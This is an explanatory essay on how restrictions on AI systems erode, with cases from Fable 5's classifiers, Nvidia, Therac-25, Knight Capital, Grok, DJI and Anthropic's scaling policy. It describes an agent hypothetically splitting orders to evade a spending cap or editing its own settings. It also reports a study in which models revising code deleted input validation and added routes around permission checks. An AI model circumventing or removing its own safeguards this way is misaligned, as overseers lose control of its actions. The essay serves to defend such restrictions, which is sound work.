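# Restrictions on AI systems: how later changes undo them, and how to make them last

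## What is a hard-coded restriction, and where in an AI system does it sit?

A restriction on an AI system is a rule that stops the system from doing something it could otherwise do. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to pick a lock even though it could, and an agent with access to a company's bank account may refuse any payment above a set sum. Developers may put such rules in the model's training, in the program code around the model, in written instructions, or only in a published policy. Whoever controls that place can usually remove the rule. That may be the developer, a customer, a stranger with a copy of the model or, in some set-ups, the AI system itself.

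People often call these rules "hard-coded", a programming term for a value written in a program's source code instead of in a settings file. Changing such a value means editing the program. This is inconvenient, but programmers do it every day, so hard-coded values are less permanent than the name suggests.

A restriction differs from a missing capability. A pocket calculator can't write poetry because it lacks the capability, not because a rule forbids it. A missing capability has to be built, often at great expense, while a restricted one becomes available once the rule is removed. Developers testing for dangerous abilities tell the two apart by removing the restriction and seeing what happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) describes giving biologists and chemists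 a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Even this version showed some tendency to consider refusing or to underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. A tester who sees only a poor answer can't always tell whether a restriction or a missing capability caused it.

### One model, two products

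A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some restrictions are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. A restriction can also sit entirely outside the weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organizations that defend critical software. It says Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights" as Mythos 5, plus additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In its launch post, it describes Mythos 5 as the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. So whatever keeps Fable 5 from helping with a cyberattack that Mythos 5 would help with is outside the weights they share.

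The restriction on Fable 5 sits in a set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. When a request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's own apps make this switch automatically and notify the user. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason code unless its developers opt in to the fallback. The fallback works as a restriction because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

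Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly indistinguishable unless the classifiers trigger, in which case the gap is large. Early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and Anthropic rates its performance in those sessions as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. In the company's cyber evaluations, with fallback switched off and no attempt to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. These are the developer's own measurements, but the company had no obvious commercial reason to invent the claim that matters here, that both products use the same weights, since it was charging the same price for both.

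Safeguards outside the weights are also easy to lift selectively. Anthropic planned to give some life scientists Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. Such safeguards can also be changed quickly. By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed how one of them behaved. This safeguard, against using the model to build rival frontier models, had at first worked without telling the user, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that it drew a massive negative reaction. Anthropic kept the overall design in a later release, whose *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards.

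### A $100 cap in seven places

Suppose a firm uses an agent to order office supplies and wants it never to place an order above $100. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, rules and code that let the model act. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, describes the harness as ordinary code, typically not AI, that controls how and for what purposes the models can be used and gives them tools such as web search. The firm can put the $100 limit in the harness, but it has other choices.

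A developer could put a $100 spending cap in an AI agent's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Here the data would be examples in which the agent turns down orders above $100. The agent would then tend strongly to refuse such orders, but later training may weaken that tendency. Nothing in the weights compares two numbers the way a line of code does, so the agent might accept an order over the cap if the price is in yen. Raising the cap to $150 means training the model again.

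Putting the restriction in the system prompt takes far less work. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and the firm adds the sentence "Never place an order above $100." The model reads that sentence along with everything else, including the text on the shop's product pages. No separate code blocks the order, so the limit holds only if the model that picks the stapler also follows the instruction. Developers use the system prompt for quick repairs. When tests showed that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and left the fix in training for future releases. Such a patch is not part of the model's weights, so a business that builds its own product on the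 model, with its own system prompt, does not receive it.

A harness setting gives the cap its first enforcement point, a piece of code or hardware that allows or refuses an action. The program that submits orders looks up a maximum in a settings file and rejects anything higher, whatever text the model produces. Anyone who can write to that file can raise the cap from $100 to $1,000, and that may include the agent if the firm has given it a tool for editing files. The check also blocks only what its wording covers. Schneier argues that nobody can list all the limitations they want and that a creative AI will find the ones they forgot. An agent that needs $120 worth of paper could place two orders of $60, and the cap would still be in force but would not limit the total. Getting round a rule in this way is a different failure from removing it, and it can happen on the first day, without anyone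 changing the cap.

The firm might prefer that the company hosting the model do the checking. A filter in the serving software, like Fable 5's classifiers, would read each response and stop any order above $100 before it left the host's servers. The firm's staff could not switch the filter off, but the host could do so for one customer or all of them without the firm finding out.

Operating-system isolation works at a lower level. The operating system controls which files a program may open and which network connections it may make, but it doesn't track dollar amounts, so it can't enforce the cap directly. It can deny the agent the card number and block every route to a shop except through a small payment program that belongs to a different user account. That program compares the price with 100. An enforcement point that lacks the information a rule depends on can only enforce a cruder rule,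 as happened with Fable 5. Three days after the release, Schneier recounts, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. It later restored the service.

In hardware, the cap could sit in a security chip that holds the secret key for authorizing payments and signs no payment above $100. Changing the chip's program requires either the right signing key or physical access and good equipment. This also makes it harder for the firm to raise the limit when it has an honest reason to do so.

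Finally, a restriction can sit in a policy document, such as the staff handbook's rule that purchasing agents may not spend more than $100 per order. The rule doesn't block any orders by itself, so it is a stated restriction, whereas the payment program's check is an enforced one. A developer can later add enforcement to a stated restriction. For example, Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic justifies its new classifier for such work by arguing that terms alone do little about "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

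The places differ most in who holds the power of change. The times below are rough ones for an ordinary deployment.

| Place | Who can change it | How fast | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; customers with access to fine-tuning; anyone at all, if the weights are public | Hours to weeks | Only by testing the model's behavior |
| System prompt | Whoever operates the application | Seconds | Rarely, unless the operator publishes the prompt |
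| Harness settings | The operator's engineers; any program that can write to the settings, which may include the agent | Seconds to minutes | Not without access to the code and settings |
| Filter in the serving software | The company that hosts the model | Minutes to days | Partly: a new block may produce a notice, while a loosened filter shows up only in tests |
| Operating-system isolation | System administrators, and anyone who obtains their privileges | Minutes | No |
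| Hardware | Whoever holds the keys to the chip's software; its maker; someone with physical access and good tools | Days, or years if it takes a new chip | Sometimes, where the chip can report what software it runs |
| Policy document | The organization's management | As fast as it can publish | Yes, if the text is public, but the text does not reveal what the system enforces |

### The reference monitor

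Computer security researchers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, warned that a single hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass its own security controls. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. You can picture the list as a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell.

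Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper proof, because otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. It must always be invoked, because any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

The report applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it failed the second requirement because it suspended that check for most of the time that the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the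 third requirement.

Of the seven versions of the $100 cap, the payment program isolated by the operating system comes closest to Anderson's standard. It can be a page of code, the agent can't edit it, and every order has to go through it unless someone later gives the agent a second way to pay. The sentence in the system prompt falls far short, because the entire language model enforces it and is too large to verify.

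Fable 5's classifiers fall somewhere in between, because they sit outside the model they control but are themselves AI systems, which no one can test exhaustively. The evidence for them therefore comes from attempts to break them. An external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards generally), although Anthropic adds that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. Anderson gave this kind of evidence little weight, because hired attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown. That seems too harsh for a filter meant to make attacks slow and costly, but it is a fair warning against treating a failed attack as proof of security.

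Few engineers today would promise that a device is "tamper proof", so the usual term is "tamper-resistant". *Tamper resistant*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as making alterations difficult, costly, or both. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector discover afterwards that someone has altered it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines tampering as an unauthorized modification that degrades a system's security services. Tamper resistance is therefore a defense only against people who lack permission. A purchasing manager with the right to raise the cap to $10,000 is not tampering, and neither is Anthropic when it lifts the cyber safeguards for a Mythos 5 customer.

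The first requirement in Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, is that nobody can alter the checking mechanism, by program or by hand, because otherwise its integrity cannot be guaranteed. The same volume warns that the vendor's next update is likely to bring a new security problem. For AI systems, this means that a restriction lasts only as long as everyone able to change its enforcement point leaves it in place. That is close to a tautology, but it becomes useful when one lists who "everyone" is. For the cap in the settings file, the list includes the firm's engineers, the supplier that ships updates to the harness, anyone with a stolen administrator's password and perhaps the agent.

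Anthropic can run Fable 5 without its classifiers, and so could a thief who copied the weights, because the classifiers would stay on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic acknowledges that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not currently believe that such attackers are making this a priority.

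## How do restrictions disappear without the developer deciding to remove them?

Anyone who can change an enforcement point can also break it by accident. A company ships the wrong file, or a technician updates only seven of eight servers, and a rule that everyone still wants stops working. The fullest accounts come from outside AI, where lawsuits, regulators and customer complaints have made the details public.

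### Nvidia's driver against Nvidia's limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Mining Ethereum required huge numbers of guesses, called hashes, and a card that made more of them per second earned more. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a limiter for the GeForce RTX 3060, a new card due on February 25. The card's driver, the program through which a computer operates it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. The limiter was a restriction because the chip itself could mine at full speed.

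Graphics card owners choose which driver they install, but Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented them from removing the driver's mining limiter, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. The handshake relied on digital signatures, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The card checked that its driver came from Nvidia, so a miner couldn't simply edit the limiter out.

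In March, Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a preview driver, version 470.05, which added support for Nvidia's computing software inside the Linux subsystem of Windows. The driver also let the RTX 3060 mine cryptocurrency at or near full speed. The Japanese outlet PC Watch reported this first, according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, and users didn't have to modify the driver or the firmware. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* puts the rate at 25 million hashes per second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million with the new driver. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations".

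The limiter stayed off only if the RTX 3060 was the computer's primary card and had a display plugged in. Otherwise, it came back after a few minutes. The driver was also for Windows, while industrial miners tend to use Linux. The mistake therefore most helped people with a single card in a home PC, who could make around $5 a day.

Nvidia took the driver off its website, but this didn't restore the limit because people had already uploaded copies elsewhere. The cards accepted version 470.05 because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature. The handshake could confirm that Nvidia had made the driver, but couldn't detect that Nvidia had forgotten to include the limiter. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limiter, so miners had had no older version to go back to. Now they had a driver without it, which they could keep using indefinitely because it had no expiry date.

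The repair came at the end of April and covered only new cards. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that cards shipping from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer. That driver was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, so those cards would reject 470.05. In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, Nvidia deliberately removed the limiter from the whole RTX 30 series. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) found no mention of the change in the driver's release notes.

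### The safeguard that was somewhere else

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Each mode needed its own beam settings and turntable position, and a mismatch could give the patient a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. Leveson and Turner (1993) recount in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety, some of it reused from the older machines.

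AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the number.

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected the letter, as she had done many times. She worked fast enough to trigger a timing fault in the software. One routine had already read the first entry and begun to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it didn't check for changes. Another routine positioned the turntable according to the corrected entry. The software didn't compare the two settings, and the screen showed "beam ready". The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and the patient died five months later. Three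 weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The eleven machines that AECL installed gave six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain editing sequences triggered the bug. The machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so for years a potentially lethal error had seemed to be a minor electrical problem.

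AECL chose to leave out the interlocks, but it did not mean to build a machine that could fire with the wrong settings. It believed that the software prevented this. The older machine's safety record seemed to support that belief, though much of that record was due to its hardware. An AI company could make the same mistake by removing an output filter because no harmful answers reach its users, when the filter is what blocks them.

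Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later engineers don't undo them by accident. They also argue that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its software, so a module that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in the next. After the recall in 1987, AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors. Hardware doesn't guarantee safety either. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

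### Old code, switched back on

Programmers often leave unused code in place, since deleting it takes work and seems to bring no benefit. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, left some on its servers for nine years. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes this code. It was a function named Power Peg in the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

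In July 2012 Knight installed a new feature that reused Power Peg's on/off flag. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. On August 1 the flag started the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received or sold. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into trades in more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million.

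Other safeguards might have limited the damage. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

### Two bad nights for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI gave two different explanations in 2025 for failures of its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. The first failure began on May 14 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when somebody changed Grok's system prompt. According to Gizmodo, xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about something else.

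xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". So xAI did have a rule about who could change the prompt, but someone was able to bypass the step that enforced it. Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor, that programs must never be able to avoid it, applies just as well to a review of employees' edits.

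The company reversed the edit and promised constant monitoring and more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Engadget pointed out in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that the company did not say what had happened to the people responsible. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the edit lacked approval. If someone with the authority to approve it did so, the change was deliberate.

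The second failure started on July 7 at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before xAI disabled it the next day. This time xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the bot replies. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought in "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning old ones no longer intended for use. The instructions were live for 16 hours.

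xAI tracked down the lines responsible by removing instructions and observing the effect. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduces its findings. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Together, xAI said, these made Grok ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to keep the user engaged, and repeat the hate speech already in a thread.

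This could happen without anyone deleting a restriction. According to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", so whatever training had taught Grok to refuse was presumably still in its weights. The added sentences overrode it. A reviewer who checked only that the old safeguards were all still there would have found nothing missing.

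xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. The checks it had promised in May were aimed at employees editing the prompt, whereas in July, on its own account, the trouble came in through other code. xAI did have one advantage over Nvidia: Grok runs on servers that the company controls, so withdrawing the bad update withdrew it for everyone.

### Language models that tidy away the checks

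Restrictions in a harness are ordinary code, which programmers increasingly ask language models to revise. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, tested how repeated revision by a model affects a program's security. They started with 24 short Python and Java programs that handled passwords, database queries, file paths and the like, each with working defenses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 96 chains of revisions.

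After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than the original program, as counted by a scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns. The rate was highest when the instruction was to add new features, at 52.8%. Even when the instruction was to make the program more secure, 28.6% of the chains got worse. The rates for the four instructions average 41%, not 43.7%, even though each instruction covered the same number of programs, so the decimals are unreliable. Counting only serious vulnerabilities, the researchers found much lower rates in three other models: 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

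The scanner also missed some losses. When asked to "simplify the code", a model deleted a function called validate_user_input, which checked what users typed before it reached the database. The remaining code used a safe form of database query, so two scanners reported no new vulnerability. In another case, a user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model added a route around the permission check. Each edit did what the user had asked, but the user hadn't mentioned the safeguard and the model had no instruction to keep it.

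One possible remedy is an acceptance gate, a test that decides whether to keep each proposed change. Chen and colleagues tried one that rejected any revision in which the scanner found a new vulnerability. With GPT-5-Nano, no chain ended with a higher number of serious vulnerabilities than it started with, according to the scanner. But according to another language model, the share of chains with more hidden security problems rose from 12.5% without the gate to 20.8% with it.

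The researchers suggest that a model may take a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. Their figures give this little support, because the total amount of code changed was almost the same with the gate as without it. The rise may also be due to chance, since it amounts to eight chains if each method ran on 96, as in the comparison of models. It is safer to conclude that the gate didn't help with problems its scanner couldn't see.

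Their full method did better, with hidden problems increasing in 2.1% of chains. Before each revision, it lists the program's protective functions and patterns, and it rejects the new version if an essential one is missing. With this check, the model completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% when nothing could be rejected. The programs were single files averaging 124 lines, so the rates may not carry over to a large product. Still, a model cleaning up a harness could plausibly mistake a spending cap for clutter and delete it, just as the validation function was deleted.

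### What a 1% risk does over 200 releases

Suppose, for illustration, that each new release of a product has a 1% chance of dropping a particular restriction. The chance that the restriction survives 200 releases is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. It has about an even chance of being gone after 69 releases, which a company that updates its product every working day would reach in a little over three months.

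If tests catch nine in ten losses before release, the risk per release falls to 0.1%, and the chance that the restriction survives all 200 releases rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. In general, if *p* is the chance that a release drops the restriction, *c* the share of losses that tests catch and *n* the number of releases, the chance of survival is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. To reach 99% over 200 releases with the same 1% risk, the tests would have to catch about 99.5% of losses. If a product has ten such restrictions that fail independently, each with an 82% chance of surviving, the chance of keeping all ten is only about 14%.

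These calculations assume that every release carries the same risk and that one release doesn't affect the next. In practice, rewriting the whole harness is riskier than adding a button, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The formula also leaves out how long a loss lasts. Grok's July lapse lasted 16 hours, while a single bad driver permanently undid the limit on RTX 3060 cards already sold.

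Tests also tend to miss the same things each time. A test suite that catches 90% of losses may catch every loss of nine restrictions and never catch the loss of a tenth. The tenth then has the same 13% chance of surviving 200 releases as it would with no tests.

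## Why do developers withdraw restrictions they announced?

Nvidia eventually removed its mining limiter on purpose, so better testing would not have kept it in place. Tests for lost restrictions help only while the developer still wants the restriction. A developer that changes its mind can edit the enforcement point and the test together. Anthropic and the drone maker DJI have each published a rule they later dropped and their reasons for dropping it, so outsiders can compare the rule with the reasons.

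### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's leading maker of civilian drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, though no law required it. A geofenced drone compares its GPS position with a map and keeps out of forbidden areas. In January 2015 a drone, apparently a DJI Phantom, crashed beside the White House, and within days DJI announced an update for its Phantom 2 models. According to the press release in sUAS News' *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update* (2015), the update added a no-fly zone that stopped Phantoms from taking off or flying within 25 kilometers of downtown Washington. DJI also planned to add no-fly zones covering more than 10,000 airports.

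DJI called its update restricting flights over Washington, D.C., mandatory, but most owners could decline it and would miss only later features, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015). The update also had bugs, and DJI rolled it back a month later. Siegel (2015), in *DJI rolls back buggy update that restricted D.C. flights*, wondered whether worries about liability had also contributed to the rollback.

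DJI later added several kinds of zone to the map, which the drone dealer heliguy describes in *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*. In a red zone, the drone could not fly unless DJI unlocked it. In a blue zone, an owner with a verified account could lift the block, and in a yellow zone, the app only showed a warning.

DJI began withdrawing the system in January 2024, in the UK and several EU countries, including Germany and France. The United States and the remaining EU countries followed in January 2025. In the US, the old no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The app still warns a pilot who is about to enter one, but the pilot can fly in anyway. Owners got the change by pressing "Update" in a pop-up.

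DJI (2025) argued that drone rules were sparse in 2013, but that authorities now publish and enforce official maps. Authorities can also use Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone much as a license plate identifies a car. In a second post, DJI added that regulators had chosen not to make geofencing compulsory, despite having more than a decade to do so. An FAA spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the agency does not require geofencing (*DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*).

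DJI also objected to the delays its restrictions caused. Pilots could get immediate official permission to fly near an airport through an automated system, but they then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. Rescue services had to wait as well. DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, said that drones had found children on the verge of hypothermia, and that delays could cost lives. In PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), he also pointed out that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere, and that drone owners could defeat the geofence by disabling GPS. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* noted that the company also stood to save some staffing costs.

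The best-placed critic, Welsh's predecessor Brendan Schulman, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He worried most about pilots who don't know the rules. This answers Welsh's point about GPS, because the geofence mainly protected against people who didn't know they were entering a no-fly zone, not those who would disable GPS to get in. DJI replied that the change in Europe had brought no evidence of increased risk, but neither its post nor the remarks by Schulman that the press quoted give any figures.

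Pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) pointed out, so it is a weak substitute for geofencing in that respect. Days before the US announcement, a DJI drone of that size damaged the wing of a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. DJI's geofencing was still active in the US at the time, so the collision is poor evidence that keeping it would have prevented such accidents. But identification only helps investigators find a pilot after an accident, and in this case the plane was already out of service by then.

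Some people suspected that DJI was retaliating against Washington, which was considering a ban on its products. DJI denied this, and it had started making the change in Europe a year earlier, which supports the denial. Its claim that the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is much harder to believe. The 2015 press release announced that drones would be unable to take off, and red zones still worked that way when DJI abolished them. DJI had turned an enforced restriction into a warning.

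European regulators may eventually want the block back. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published two years after DJI's change, commits the Commission to assessing the technical conditions for geofencing that could keep compliant drones from straying into sensitive areas.

### Anthropic's promise to hold back

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for its own conduct, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

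The policy set thresholds for what a model could do. One was the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons of mass destruction. If Anthropic couldn't show that a new model was well below this threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included protecting the weights from theft by non-state attackers. A higher threshold was substantial help to a state's weapons program, for which Anthropic expected to require a further level, ASL-4, that it had not yet defined.

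Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. The two differ greatly for models that could help expert teams make novel biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with them, including by stealing the weights. It promises protections for its own models that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more uses, along with policy proposals for governments.

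In return, Anthropic now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining the dangers of its models and the safeguards in force, with outside review in some circumstances. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says these goals are not "hard commitments".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

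Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected to take the early steps alone and the expensive ones alongside others, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to put the later safeguards in place by itself. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged in a report that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

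These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it dropped the promise because it expected that keeping it would become harmful.

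This argument's weak point is that competition was the obvious threat to such a promise from the start. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are continuing development, because a company with no rivals gives up little by waiting. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The RSP was therefore not an unconditional promise, though the wording of the summary encouraged people to read it as one.

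In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the think tank GovAI calls the new reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It would rather see a developer be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. But it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

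Unlike DJI's update, Anthropic's new policy didn't switch off any existing safeguard. The ASL-3 protections remained, and Fable 5 still launched with its biology classifiers. Users and governments lost an assurance about models that did not exist yet, and the value of that assurance is hard to measure. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

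### A promise worth making and worth breaking

Economists and strategists call this a commitment problem. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his hostage go. The hostage would promise not to identify him, but both know that he would have no reason to keep quiet once free, so the promise is useless. Schelling suggested that the hostage confess to a crime of his own, which the kidnapper could reveal if the hostage broke his word. The hostage would then have a reason to keep his promise, and the kidnapper could believe it and release him.

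Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even well-meaning governments have the same problem. A government promises patents so that people will invent things. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, so a government that chose the best policy afresh each day would break the promise. Inventors would expect this and invent less. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

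Suppose an AI developer promises not to release a certain kind of model until it has better safeguards. In this invented example, the promise is worth $10 million in customers, recruits and goodwill if people believe it. There is a 30% chance that a rival will release such a model first, in which case keeping the promise will cost $15 million in lost sales. Otherwise, keeping it will cost $2 million. The expected cost is 0.3 × $15 million + 0.7 × $2 million = $5.9 million, which is less than $10 million, so the promise is worth making.

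Suppose the rival does release its model. The developer has already had the benefit of the 10, so it compares the 15 it would lose by keeping the restriction with the 8 in reputation it would lose by withdrawing it. It withdraws the restriction and saves 7. The developer would keep the restriction if withdrawing it brought an additional loss of more than 7, such as a fine or a lost contract. It would also keep the restriction if it would lose less than 8 by doing so, perhaps because a law held the rival to the same rule.

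The developer's customers can do this calculation too. If they expect it to abandon the promise in exactly the situation where it would matter, they will give it less credit from the start, say 3 instead of 10. A developer that is free to withdraw can expect to lose 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8, which is more than 3, so the promise is no longer worth making. A developer that could bind itself would have a net gain of 10 − 5.9 = 4.1, so, like the hostage, it would benefit from losing the option to back out.

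Anthropic's history fits this pattern fairly well. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place when, by its own account, the burden was reasonable, and it changed the policy before reaching levels where the burden might be prohibitive. DJI still had to review requests, but it probably gained less from reassuring regulators, who now had their own rules.

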